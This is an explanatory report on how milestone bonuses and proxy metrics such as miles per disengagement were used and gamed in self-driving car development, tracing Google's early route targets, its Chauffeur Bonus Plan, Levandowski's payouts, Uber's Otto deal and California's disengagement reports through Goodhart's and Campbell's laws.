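# Milestone Bonuses, Proxy Metrics and Goodhart's Law in Self-Driving Car Development

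## Milestones, proxy metrics and Goodhart's law

Milestone bonuses are payments that a company promises in advance for reaching a stated result. Developers of self-driving cars have used them because the work takes many years and brings in almost no revenue along the way. Google started its car project in 2009, and late in 2015 it paid early staff bonuses that in some cases ran to millions of dollars, according to the Daily Herald's *Supersized payouts fuel departures at Google car project*. The project later became Waymo, which opened its driverless service to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020, nearly five years after the payouts (Waymo, 2020). Staff had earned large rewards for progress toward a product that did not exist yet, which needs explaining but does not necessarily imply wrongdoing.

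### Why a self-driving project needs proxies

A self-driving project aims to build a car that drives safely, with no human in charge, in the conditions ordinary drivers meet. Nobody can observe this directly in a week or a year of testing, because the failures that matter most are so rare. There are about 1.09 deaths on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), written for the American policy research organisation RAND, calculates how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it does no worse.

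Their method starts from R, the chance of completing any single mile without a death. The chance of completing n such miles in a row is Rⁿ, and a fleet that does so has demonstrated its reliability with confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ. Solving for the distance gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R). With the human death rate and a confidence of 95%, n is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and there could be no deaths along the way. Estimating the death rate to within 20% is harder than showing that it lies below a limit. It would take about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

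Google's test cars covered roughly 1.3 million miles in automated mode between 2009 and 2015, with 11 crashes and no deaths. Human drivers average 0.014 deaths over that distance. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had a more than 98% chance of finishing without a death, and a fleet twice as deadly about a 97% chance, so nobody could have told the two apart by the absence of deaths. Developers also almost always tested with trained people behind the wheel, ready to take control, so the record reflected the combined performance of the car and the person.

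A company in this position has to count something that happens more often. A *proxy metric* is a quantity that people measure because the real goal is hard to measure directly. Miles driven and the number of minor crashes are both examples. Minor crashes are common enough to be informative fairly early. By Kalra and Paddock's method, a few million miles without a crash would be enough to establish a tolerable crash rate. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million Waymo miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

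Direct evidence on the most serious crashes came much later. Through June 2026, Waymo had logged about 271 million miles with no human driver, close to the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fleet with a perfect record. By Waymo's own comparison, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over that distance. The result is strong, but it covers five metropolitan areas, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. It also came seventeen years after the project began, too late for a manager setting bonuses in 2011 or deciding in 2014 whether to keep funding the work.

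Even choosing a proxy has been hard. In the summer of 2017, Uber's self-driving unit asked RAND to help build a framework for measuring the safety of automated vehicles. Nine years later, Scanlon, Kusano and their colleagues at Waymo were still pointing out that the crash reports companies file with the American road-safety regulator leave out the number of miles driven. A reader therefore can't tell from the reports whether ten crashes happened over a million miles or a hundred million.

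### The vocabulary of testing and of milestone pay

Until a company trusts its software, it tests with a *safety driver* (an "operator" in Uber's documents), who sits in the car, watches the road and takes over when needed. A *disengagement* (Uber's word is "intervention") is a switch from automated to human driving because of a failure or for safety. *Miles per disengagement* is the number of automated miles divided by the number of disengagements, so a fleet that covers 50,000 miles with 20 disengagements scores 2,500. The score depends on the software, but also on the roads, on which takeovers the company decides to count, and on the temperament of the safety drivers. A nervous safety driver lowers the score by taking over more often, but may well make the testing safer.

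A *driverless* car operates on public roads with nobody aboard who is responsible for driving. A *robotaxi* carries paying passengers under automated driving, but it may still have a human monitor aboard. A company can therefore announce a robotaxi launch without having driverless cars.

In a pay or funding plan, a *milestone* is a result that the parties agree in advance will trigger a payment, a funding instalment or a decision. If an award or investment is split into instalments, each one is a *tranche*, which the payer releases when its condition is met. A *gate* is a condition that must hold before the payer releases any money, whatever the other results are. Suppose a plan pays one tranche at 10,000 miles per disengagement and another at the first driverless trip, with a gate that no one has been hurt. The team cannot then make up for an injury by driving more miles, as it could if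 the plan only subtracted points for injuries.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known warning about proxies comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so many began to target the quantity of money. This quantity can be defined in several ways, and each country picked the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships with income had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

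Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, stated his law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia printed two of his papers in the conference volumes a year later. The law states that a statistical pattern which has held in the past will probably break down once the authorities lean on it "for control purposes". His encyclopedia entry on the subject, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), says the law began as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no theory.

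Goodhart's law is narrower than people often assume. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that it concerns real regularities that depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. When those institutions change, the people in them behave differently. Banks, for instance, can easily create new types of financial asset, as McIntyre (2000) notes, and lending then moves out of whatever category the authorities have restricted. Goodhart's entry adds that authorities who set a target also want to show that they have met it, so they may change their own conduct or ignore manipulation by those they regulate. A chief executive who has announced a launch date has a similar incentive.

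Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, reached a related conclusion at about the same time. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, think Campbell arguably has the better claim to priority. Under Campbell's law, the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt" the very activity that it is there to monitor. In one of Campbell's cases, a schooling experiment in Texarkana, private contractors earned money according to how much each pupil's test score rose, and they taught the children the answers to particular questions on the final test. Another case concerned the share of crimes that a police force solves. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved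 burglaries, including some the burglar had probably not committed, which improved the police figures but made the courts' decisions less just.

Most people now know Goodhart's law in a later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," which comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. Strathern was following Keith Hoskin, who had written much the same in a book chapter on accountability the year before. Her example was the 2.1, the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get a 2.1, the less useful the grade is for judging any one of them.

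Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern make three different claims, which can be illustrated with miles per disengagement. Goodhart's law predicts that the figure, which used to rise as the software improved, will stop doing so once managers use it to guide decisions. Campbell's law predicts damage to the testing as well, since safety drivers may hesitate to take over when each takeover costs the team money. Strathern's point is that once every team has trained for the same target and reached it, the figure no longer distinguishes good teams from mediocre ones, even if all of them have really improved. The blog post *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different* quotes Cat Hicks's view that people in the technology industry who cite Goodhart mostly mean Campbell. The distinction matters for self-driving cars because a corrupted test programme can hurt someone on the road, whereas a useless metric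 wastes money.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

None of the three explained in detail how a measure diverges from a goal, which Manheim and Garrabrant set out to do. They define a Goodhart effect as occurring when the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapses under optimisation. In their basic model, someone who cannot observe the goal G picks a threshold and accepts whatever scores at least that much on a measure M. A milestone has this form. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

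**Regressional.** Selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the error in it. *A team ships the software release that had the best week of tests, and part of what it has picked is a week of light traffic.*

Suppose a release's test score is M = G + E, where G is its true quality and E is the error in the test. Assume that G and E are independent and follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with a mean of zero and the same variance. If a release scores m, G and E each have an expected value of m/2, because they have identical distributions and enter the sum in the same way. A release that the team chose because it scored 4 therefore has an expected true quality of 2. The other 2 points are expected test error, which will probably not recur if the release is tested again next week.

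The even split comes from the equal variances. In general, the expected worth of the release is m multiplied by Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E)). If the error has three times the variance of true quality, the release that scored 4 has an expected worth of only 1, and if the error has one third the variance, the expected worth is 3. In each case the higher-scoring release is still the better bet, but the team expects too much of it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of artificial agents, therefore calls this the easiest form to beat, since anyone who knows how noisy the test is can use Bayes' theorem to mark the score down. Manheim and Garrabrant nonetheless call it unavoidable, because every inexact measure is subject to it.

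Milestones are especially vulnerable to Goodhart's law when a team can attempt them repeatedly. Suppose a company pays a bonus for finishing a difficult route once without human help, and its car has a 10% chance of doing so on any attempt. Over twenty attempts, the chance of at least one clean run is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The team is therefore likely to earn the bonus within the rules, even though the car still fails on 90% of attempts.

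The mild result also depends on the assumption that errors are normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses the same equation but lets the error take extreme values more often. If very large errors are sufficiently more common than very large values of the goal, M and G are negatively correlated among the top scores, so pushing the measure higher makes things worse. As a cruder example, suppose the test is exact, except that in one release out of a thousand a logging fault adds 20 points. If true quality varies by about one point either way, a score of 3 almost certainly means a very good release, while a score of 20 almost certainly means an average release with a logging fault.

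Real testing is also likely to violate the assumption that errors are independent of the goal, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to cases where they are not. In driving, the dependence could work against the company. As its software improves, a company tends to test it on harder streets, where safety drivers take over more often, and the score then understates the improvement.

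**Extremal.** The proxy tracks the goal in the ordinary range and parts from it at the extremes. *When a car needs help every ten miles, fewer takeovers mean better driving; when it needs help every ten thousand, fewer takeovers may mean that the safety driver has stopped watching.*

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal failure into two kinds. In the first, the people who built the measure fitted too simple a curve to too few observations. In the second, the relationship itself changes past some point, as when a wind gauge reads low in winds stronger than it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional failure to interpolating and extremal failure to extrapolating, and considers the extremal kind harder to foresee because the change can be abrupt. Using minor crashes as a proxy for deaths carries this risk. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death, based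 on figures in Kalra and Paddock, but software fails for different reasons than people do, so its ratio may differ.

**Causal.** Whoever manages by the measure intervenes in a way that breaks the link between measure and goal. *A company moves its test fleet from city streets to motorways, and miles per disengagement triple with the same software.*

This can happen without noise or extreme values, and even when managers understand how the variables affect one another. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains pupils in the general skill of taking tests. Scores on two different tests used to be correlated partly because some pupils had that skill and others lacked it. Once all of them have it, a score on one test is a poorer guide to the other. The pupils may be no worse off, but the teacher has lost some of the information the scores used to provide. A company that moves its fleet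 to the motorway loses information in a similar way.

**Adversarial.** Another person, with aims of their own, acts on the measure. *Engineers who will get a bonus for a month with no more than ten disengagements log the eleventh as a planned lunch stop.*

A bonus can create this situation. Manheim and Garrabrant write the agent's goal after the incentive as its original goal plus the regulator's metric. Engineers still want what they wanted before, whether that was to build a safe car or to go home early, but now they also want to raise the metric. In the classic example, which Manheim and Garrabrant call "supposed", British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. They also include agents who leave the records alone but optimize the metric so hard that the extremal mechanism sets in or the regressional error grows.

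### Cheating, misdirected effort and weak measures

A team can reach its target and still have a car that cannot drive itself. This can happen for different reasons, but critics tend to call all of them gaming the metric.

The lunch stop in the log is cheating because someone reported a result that did not happen. A bonus can also skew the work of an honest team. If the bonus depends on one route with a difficult left turn across traffic, the engineers may spend the spring on left turns and put off their work on school buses, which the car never meets on that route. They work hard and report accurately, and the car completes the route, but they have neglected unmeasured work to focus on what is measured. Economists call this the *multitask problem*.

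Misdirected effort is probably more common than cheating, and the people involved seldom see it as gaming. HEPI's *When university metrics backfire* (2026) describes academics who choose research topics to suit journals and polish their teaching indicators. Its author considers some of this defensive behaviour by people trying to survive in a demanding system. Misdirected effort can be hard to distinguish from cheating. The Texarkana contractors argued that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test, and that they had delivered it. Most observers still thought it a scandal. When Campbell wrote, people still disagreed about whether it would have been acceptable to drill the children on similar questions from other tests.

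Cheating and misdirected effort are responses to reward, but a measure can also be weak from the start. Google's 1.3 million miles without a death could not have established the cars' fatality rate even if every engineer had been on a flat salary. Similarly, regressional error appears as soon as a company chooses releases by a noisy score, with or without a bonus.

One way to tell which of them is happening is to ask what would change without the payment. Nobody would have a reason to make the false log entry, and the engineers would work on the school buses, but the fatality estimate would be as uncertain as before. Few companies run that experiment, so outsiders have to look for other evidence. Records that contradict the reported figure point to cheating. If effort is misdirected, performance should improve on the rewarded task after the company announces the reward and lag on similar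 unrewarded tasks. A poor match between the number and the goal is not, by itself, evidence of either.

The years-long gap between Google's payouts and the opening in Phoenix is a mismatch of that sort. It also fits a more ordinary explanation, that a milestone can mark a real halfway point and a team can deserve to be paid for reaching it. Choosing among these explanations requires a closer look at what Google asked its engineers to achieve and what it had promised them in return.

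## Google's driving targets and bonuses, 2009–2016

Google first wanted its engineers to prove that a self-driving car was possible. In 2009, Google co-founder Larry Page asked Sebastian Thrun for a car that could drive itself anywhere in the world. Thrun, a roboticist whose Stanford team had won a desert race for robot vehicles in 2005, refused. He recalls in Search Engine's *Are you a good driver?* (2026), a podcast episode with several of the project's early staff, that he expected software written for an empty desert to kill somebody on Market Street in San Francisco. Page repeated the request and eventually asked for the technical reason why nobody could do it, but Thrun could not think of one.

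### The two founding targets

A car that drives anywhere is hard to plan for, so Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin gave the team two narrower targets. The first was to drive 100,000 miles safely on public roads. The second, which became known as the Larry 1K, was to complete each of ten 100-mile routes in California without a human takeover. Page and Brin picked the routes by searching Google Maps for roads that looked difficult. The routes included the Bay Bridge, Lake Tahoe, Highway 1 to Los Angeles, Market Street and the hairpin bends of Lombard Street.

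The original team had 11 engineers according to Search Engine, and about 12 according to CleanTechnica's *Autonomy* (2018), a review of a book about the field. The team fitted eight Toyota Priuses with cameras, radar and a spinning laser scanner. Each car carried a safety driver at the wheel and a colleague who watched a screen and called out any mismatch between the sensor readings and the road. On the first outing in ordinary traffic, the car weaved a foot or two from side to side. It had done the same on the runway where the team practised, but the runway was so wide that nobody had noticed.

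The team finished its first route by December 2009 and its last about nine months later, according to Waymo's *In the driver's seat*. The engineers had expected the routes to take two years. They met the mileage target at about the same time. Business Insider reports a total of more than 140,000 miles by 2010.

The mileage target was a weak test of the car because it didn't penalise takeovers and allowed driving on any public road. At an average of 40 miles per hour, eight cars could cover 100,000 miles in about eight working weeks, with the safety drivers taking over as often as they liked. The driving exposed the software to a lot of real traffic, which is a good reason to do it, but the total mileage was weak evidence of how well the car drove and weaker evidence of how it would drive somewhere harder. Dmitri Dolgov, who led the software work, made this point when he compared Google's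 experience with Tesla's in 2016. "There are miles and there are miles," he told Korosec (2016), in *Google's Self-Driving Cars Have More Driving Experience Than Any Human*. By then most of Google's miles were on city streets, whereas in the early years they had been almost entirely on California highways.

### What the retry rule allowed

The ten routes were less strict than they look, because although one takeover spoiled a run, the team lost only the time it took to go out again. Search Engine compares the Larry 1K to a video game, in which the engineers could retry a route until the car completed it once, then move on to the next. One of them remembers returning to the office after a failure, regrouping, setting off again at about eleven at night and completing the route by one in the morning.

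A simple calculation shows how good a car such a rule requires. Suppose the car needs a takeover once every m miles on average, and is equally likely to need one anywhere on the road. The number of takeovers in 100 miles then follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 100/m, and the chance of having none is exp(−100/m). If the car needs a takeover every 50 miles on average, the mean is 2 and the chance of having none is e⁻², or 0.135. The car would then need an average of 1/0.135, or about 7.4, attempts to complete each route, and about 74 to complete all ten.

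| Average miles between takeovers | Chance that one attempt is clean | Expected attempts to finish ten routes | Chance that all ten first attempts are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.8% | 546 | practically zero |
| 50 | 13.5% | 74 | 1 in 485 million |
| 100 | 36.8% | 27 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 200 | 60.7% | 16 | 1 in 148 |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 11 | 37% |

For an even chance of ten clean first attempts, a car would have to average about 1,440 miles between takeovers.

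Most of the 74 attempts would be short, because the team could give up at the first takeover. If the car averages m miles between takeovers, the expected distance to get one clean run is m(exp(100/m) − 1), not counting the trip back to the start. That is 319 miles when m is 50, or about 3,200 miles for all ten routes. The engineers had to drive 100,000 miles anyway, and even a car that needed help every 16 miles could be expected to complete all ten clean runs within that distance.

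These figures describe what the rule allowed and don't measure how well the cars drove in 2010. Search Engine establishes that the team retried routes but gives no count of the attempts. The model also leaves out the engineers' work between attempts. When a run failed, they learned what the car couldn't handle and worked on it. Failures also often recur in the same place. If the software can't manage a particular merge, the car will fail there every time until the engineers change the code, so a clean run shows that they have. Most of the retries probably followed repairs like this, which is ordinary engineering.

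The engineers knew all ten routes in advance, and a fix for one merge may not help with the next. The rule also counted a run that started at eleven at night the same as one that started at five in the afternoon, although the later run would usually meet less traffic.

Even success at the first attempt would have proved little about a car's reliability. Kalra and Paddock's formula for death rates also applies to takeovers. By that formula, one 100-mile run without a takeover shows, with 95% confidence, only that the car averages more than about 33 miles between takeovers. Ten such runs with no retries would raise the figure to about 334 miles.

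None of this matters much for the question Page had put to Thrun. X, Google's research laboratory, explains the early driving as an effort to prove that a car could drive itself at all. Search Engine's episode sums up the test as "Can you even make this happen once?", and one success is enough to answer that. The ten routes therefore measured what they were meant to. They become a bad proxy only if someone uses them to predict how the car would do on an eleventh route, or on the same ten the following week.

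The targets also gave the team a common purpose, and even a crude target may well have been better than none. Search Engine's host, PJ Vogt, observes that with such a specific mission, nobody had to squabble about why they were there. The team celebrated finishing the last route with a party at Thrun's house. Chris Urmson, who ran the project day to day, remembers that they then wondered "okay, and now what?" Some at Google wanted to sell an assistant that a human driver would supervise, while others wanted to replace the driver. They debated buying Tesla, then worth about $2 billion. Don Burnett, an engineer who worked on how the cars planned their movements, complains that the years that followed lacked urgency, with money that felt infinite and no clear idea of who the product was for.

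### From ten routes to a first driverless ride

In May 2012, about two years after Google's car had completed its ten hard routes, officials from Nevada's motor vehicle department tested one of the Priuses on open roads. The car passed almost immediately, according to *How Google’s Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test* in IEEE Spectrum, which obtained the driving log. Business Insider's *Google's Self-Driving Cars Are Not Always So Hands Off* recounts that, according to the notes, the car couldn't do a roundabout, and when roadworks partly blocked the way it switched between automated and manual modes and braked to a halt. Urmson, who was in the driver's seat, took over.

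Google's self-driving car had covered 400,000 miles by February 2013, but *ELC* (Edge, 2013), a report on a talk by the Google engineer Andrew Chatham, describes it as by no means a finished product. Later that year, the journalist Burkhard Bilger put the total at more than half a million miles without the car causing an accident. In the passage that *On Google's self-driving car* reproduces, he adds that a human driver had always been there to take over from the computer in tight spots.

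City streets turned out to be the larger part of the problem. The founders' list had included Market Street and Lombard Street, so the car had driven some of the most awkward streets in San Francisco, but the team spent the next couple of years on freeways, which Urmson considered a simpler problem, before it turned to cities in earnest. *The First Look at How Google's Self-Driving Car Handles City Streets*, in The Atlantic Cities, describes a reporter's later ride around Mountain View, during which the safety driver, Brian Torcellini, took over twice in little more than half an hour. The first time, orange cones had closed the lane and the car did not merge into the empty lane next to it. The second time, a utility truck cut in and Torcellini braked, though he thought afterwards that the car would have stopped by itself.

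Torcellini's second takeover was good practice, even though it would have spoiled the run under the Larry 1K's rules. Search Engine stresses how careful Google's drivers were in the early testing, but the rule against takeovers put them under the kind of pressure Campbell's law predicts.

Dolgov told Korosec that the project had solved the first 90% of the problem within two years and had spent most of its time since then on the last 10%. The team pursued its founding targets during roughly those two years. Six years later, the engineers were still working on how the cars handled construction zones, cyclists' hand signals and emergency vehicles. Someone who saw how quickly the team completed the routes, and assumed that pace would continue, would have expected the last 10% to take less than three months.

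Three rides by Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, give a fair record of the progress of Google's cars. In 2012 he rode with a test driver and a police escort, and in 2014 he rode in a closed parking lot. In the autumn of 2015 he rode alone through public streets, with no test driver or police escort. Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016) calls this the world's first fully driverless ride on public roads. The large bonuses followed within a few months.

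### The Chauffeur Bonus Plan

At the time, each finished route earned the engineers a $13.99 bottle of sparkling wine, which they signed. Much larger payments came through the Chauffeur Bonus Plan, named after the project's internal title. Its best-known beneficiary was Anthony Levandowski, who worked on the cars' hardware and later went to Uber. In *Debtor’s Complaint for Declaratory Relief, Specific Performance, and Damages*, a suit he brought against Uber in 2020 during his bankruptcy, Levandowski says that Google invited him to join the plan partly as a reward for past contributions, including the ten routes and more than 300,000 miles of automated driving by 2012. By his account, then, meeting the founding targets led to bonus money indirectly and years later.

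The plan was to pay its members a percentage of Project Chauffeur's valuation, starting at the end of 2015. Levandowski says his initial percentage was higher than anyone else's. Reports put the shares between 0.5% and 10%, say members could collect them only after four years, and trace the plan to engineers who had threatened to leave. In its later litigation with Waymo, Uber described the bonus as a substitute for stock in a start-up. Pulse Nigeria's *Uber says its former engineer had a good reason to allegedly take* reports that, according to the filing, Levandowski's bonus would grow with the project's value inside Google. An engineer who believed in self-driving cars could get rich from them without leaving to found a company.

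Accounts differ on when the bonus system began. A Bloomberg report carried by the Daily Herald dates it to 2010, soon after Google unveiled its first self-driving vehicle. Courthouse News' *Jury Won't Hear 'Motive' for Theft of Waymo Secrets* reports that Uber's lawyers placed it after Google's purchase of two of Levandowski's companies in 2011. Both could be right if Google devised the system in 2010 and formalized it the next year. The later date fits the payout better, because a four-year wait that ended in late 2015 must have begun in late 2011.

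The sources also describe the mechanism in two ways. Levandowski refers to a percentage of the project's valuation. In the Bloomberg account, some staff received bonuses and equity on top of their salaries, and Google held these awards in a special entity. After several years, it multiplied them by a number based on periodic valuations of the project and paid out some or all of the result. One team member had a multiplier of 16 on awards built up over four years, which would have turned $500,000 into $8 million. The two descriptions may be equivalent, since a percentage stake also grows in proportion to the valuation.

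These payments showed up in the accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Operating expenses in the last quarter of 2015 rose by about $0.8 billion, or 14%, to $6.6 billion. On the earnings call, Ruth Porat, the chief financial officer, attributed the rise mainly to research and development, and in particular to "expenses resulting from project milestones in Other Bets established several years ago". Other Bets is Alphabet's name for its ventures outside the main Google business. Porat did not name the project, but a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that she meant the car team's pay.

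Her word "milestones" suggests that the engineers had reached some technical result that Google had set in advance, and they may have. But the plan, as Levandowski describes it, paid according to a valuation on a particular date, and Bloomberg reported that the precise metrics behind the payouts are not known. The valuers may have given heavy weight to takeovers per mile or to Mahan's ride, or they may equally have looked at the taxi market and at what investors would pay for a rival. Without the metrics, it is impossible to say whether engineers could have distorted them, let alone whether anyone did.

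A valuation is an odd proxy. It includes everything that might make the project worth money, so a team cannot raise it much by driving up and down an empty motorway, as it could with a count of miles. But it also changes for reasons that have nothing to do with the team. By 2015, Bloomberg noted, Toyota and Tesla had announced plans for automated driving, and analysts were predicting that the technology would transform the car industry. Such news can raise a self-driving project's valuation overnight without any change in how the cars drive. A valuation also reflects expectations about the future, so the engineers could be paid years before the service opened.

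### Levandowski's $120 million

The best-documented payment is Levandowski's. In a list of questions its lawyers planned to ask him at trial, Waymo (2017) put it at about $120 million, paid in late 2015 and mid-2016. Levandowski says he received over $127 million in total for his work on the project, most of it in December 2015 and mid-August 2016. The two figures are consistent if he received the other $7 million or so at other times.

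The sum is hard to reconcile with the reported terms. Google reportedly valued the project at $4.5 billion at the end of 2015. Ten per cent of that is $450 million, but Levandowski, who had the highest percentage in the plan, received $127 million, or 2.8% of the valuation.

The 10% may have been a share of a bonus pool rather than of the whole project. The pool would then have held about $1.2 billion, which is hard to reconcile with a quarter in which Alphabet's total expenses rose by $0.8 billion, though Google may have spread the cost over several quarters. Alternatively, Google may have paid only part of what the awards were worth, which would be consistent with Bloomberg's phrase "some or all". Or the percentage may have shrunk, since Levandowski calls it an "initial allocation" and start-up founders' stakes are commonly diluted when others join. Dilution seems the most natural explanation,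 but it remains a guess without the plan's formula.

The amount of the bonus depended on Google's own valuation, so Google helped determine how much it owed. Travis Kalanick, Uber's former chief executive, said in a deposition that Levandowski had been "incredibly worried" that Google would not pay him properly. Uber used this worry in its defence after Waymo accused Levandowski of taking its trade secrets to Uber. He had downloaded some 14,000 files shortly before he left Google, and Uber said he took them to show that he had earned his bonus. Waymo called the story fictitious and said that it had paid him on time.

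A magistrate judge signalled in 2017 that the jury would not hear Uber's explanation, because Uber wanted to reveal one conversation with Levandowski while keeping others from the same evening secret. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret. He admitted downloading an internal document that tracked the project's progress, intending to use it to benefit himself and Uber, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The plea covers only that document, but it makes it harder to believe that the bonus explains everything he took. Whatever his motives, the dispute shows a practical weakness of the bonus plan, which is that an engineer can check how many miles a car has driven far more easily than a valuation that an employer makes for its own purposes.

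### Retention and departures

Larry Page reportedly defended the pay system by saying it worked. If its purpose was to keep the team together until the end of 2015, he has a reasonable case. Levandowski says he grew increasingly dissatisfied with the project's slow progress, and he was already talking to Uber in 2015, but he did not resign until 27 January 2016, weeks after the first large payment. Other companies were prepared to pay heavily for such people. Jalopnik's *This One Paragraph Illustrates The Insane Payouts For Silicon Valley's Autonomous Tech* gives a going rate of as much as $10 million an engineer. By comparison, a bonus of a few million dollars for someone who had stayed for years does not look extravagant, but the same cannot be said of Levandowski's much larger one.

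A bonus plan can also retain employees without getting them to work. Pierre Droz, a Google engineer, testified that Levandowski was responsible for managing the laser team but was "rarely at work", left much of the managing to Droz and others, and had other businesses. Waymo filed this testimony against Levandowski in a lawsuit, so it calls for some caution, but the incentive it describes is plausible. The plan rewarded the value of the whole project, so a member with a large share would profit from his colleagues' work whether or not he came in.

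Once staff had received their bonuses, the money no longer gave them a reason to stay. Departures rose in 2016. Bloomberg's sources said some people were frustrated with the pace, some doubted the new leader, John Krafcik, and others wanted to start their own companies. The payouts made it easier to leave, because several veterans no longer needed the job. Urmson left in August and began working on a start-up. Bryan Salesky, another former Google car executive, started Argo AI, which soon received a $1 billion investment from Ford.

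A four-year condition gives people no reason to stay for a fifth year unless they have something else to wait for. Google's plan was even looser in Levandowski's case, since he received his second large payment after he had resigned, whichever of the two reported dates is correct. According to one report on the litigation, Waymo dated the last bonus to April 2016. August is better supported, because Levandowski gives that date himself and Waymo, in its complaint, places the final payment shortly before the announcement on 18 August that Uber was buying his new company.

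Fortune (2017) reported that Waymo called the incentive payments "unjust enrichment" in arbitration. When the car project became a separate business in December 2016, Google replaced the old plan with a pay structure that treated all employees alike. Porat had hinted at a change early that year, when she told analysts that the company wanted to be disciplined with its resources and described the expense as a milestone "established some time ago".

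### Uber's terms for Otto

Levandowski and Lior Ron, a colleague from Google, launched the self-driving truck company Otto nearly two weeks before Levandowski resigned, according to the court-approved timeline in Fortune (2018). Uber signed a term sheet with Otto in February 2016 and closed the purchase in August. In Fortune's *Uber’s $680 Million Gut-Punch to Google* (2016), Ron put the price at 1% of Uber's stock. That was worth about $680 million, including earn-outs (payments that depend on later results). Otto's existing employees were also to get 20% of the profits from its trucking business. At the time, Otto was less than a year old and had no product on the market.

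The real terms came out a year later and were less generous. Cameron Poetzscher, an Uber executive, testified that the company had paid $100,000 in cash and promised approximately 12 million shares, "contingent on meeting milestones". At Uber's 2016 valuation those shares were worth about $566 million, according to IEEE Spectrum's *By Firing Anthony Levandowski, Uber Got Otto on the Cheap*. The $100,000 may have been a single sum for the whole company. IEEE Spectrum presumed that each Otto employee received that much, but Ron later testified that he had made only $20,000 on the deal.

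Levandowski's portion was 5.3 million Uber shares, none of which had vested when Uber fired him in May 2017 for refusing to cooperate with its investigation into Waymo's allegations. Reuters' *Former Waymo Engineer Got $250 Million in Uber Stock After Leaving Alphabet* (2017) reported that the shares began vesting the day after he left Google. Uber explained that it had backdated the start of the vesting period so that his months at Otto would count.

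Google paid according to its own estimate of its project's value on a certain date, whereas Uber promised stock for technical results that Otto's engineers had yet to deliver, and set deadlines for them. Courthouse News reported that when Waymo's lawyer Charles Verhoeven suggested at trial that the milestones had given Levandowski a great incentive, Kalanick answered that the team could "still get the entire incentive without hitting those deadlines" if the driverless car programme succeeded overall. This provision seems sensible, because engineers who are running late have less reason to rush or fake a result when they can still earn the stock by making the car work.

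The terms protected Uber from paying for failure. Nina Qi, who worked on the deal at Uber, had projected 295,000 fully autonomous trips in 2017. Asked at the trial how many Uber had made, she replied, "Based on my knowledge, none," according to Techyes. Ron's $20,000 would have been millions if Otto had met its benchmarks.

The profit share tied pay even more closely to a working product, since trucks must make a profit before anyone can take 20% of it. BloombergQuint's *Otto Co-Founder Returns to Uber to Run Trucking Business* (2018) reports that Uber reworked the agreement in 2018 and gave shareholders in Otto Trucking, the separate company that held the profit-sharing rights, a stake in Uber Freight, Uber's existing trucking business. Their reward then depended on the value of a freight company that was already operating with human drivers.

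The milestones covered what Otto's engineers would build. On 11 April 2016, Uber signed another agreement, which dealt with how they might have acquired their knowledge. Uber agreed to pay the legal costs of Levandowski and others, and any award against them, if a former employer sued over "bad acts" committed before that date, including deliberate theft of trade secrets. Levandowski was protected only for acts he had truthfully disclosed to Uber's investigators, who had not finished their work when Uber signed. The milestones may have saved Uber some stock, but its settlement with Waymo in February 2018 cost about $245 million.

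## Miles and disengagements as public measures of progress, 2014–2026

Google did not publish the metrics behind its payouts, and Uber's terms for Otto came out only in court, so outsiders followed the progress of self-driving cars through figures from California. Under 2014 rules, companies testing such cars on the state's public roads had to report to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) each year how far the cars had driven in automated mode and how often they had disengaged. California paid nobody for good results, but journalists ranked companies by the figures, and every company had an interest in ranking high.

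### What companies had to count

The legal definition of a disengagement, which VentureBeat quotes, covered technical failures and cases where safe operation required the safety driver to take "immediate manual control of the vehicle". A technical failure usually leaves a trace in the logs, but companies had to use their own judgement to decide whether safety had required a takeover of one of their cars. Brian Torcellini's takeover for the utility truck in Mountain View, for example, may not have been needed, and a company could argue for or against reporting one like it.

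The definition also did not cover mistakes when nobody took over from the car. Critics gave VentureBeat the example of a car that runs a red light to avoid hitting pedestrians who are about to cross. If the safety driver doesn't intervene, there is no disengagement to report.

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the rules that replaced the disengagement reporting rule in 2026 describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. That is much broader than the old rule's definition, so even the regulator's reading of the rule was uncertain, and companies probably did not all count in the same way.

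VentureBeat called the reports one of the few metrics for comparing the industry's leaders. Sixty permit holders drove about 2.88 million automated miles in California in 2019. The table gives results for eight of them, and some of the ratios are calculated from VentureBeat's counts.

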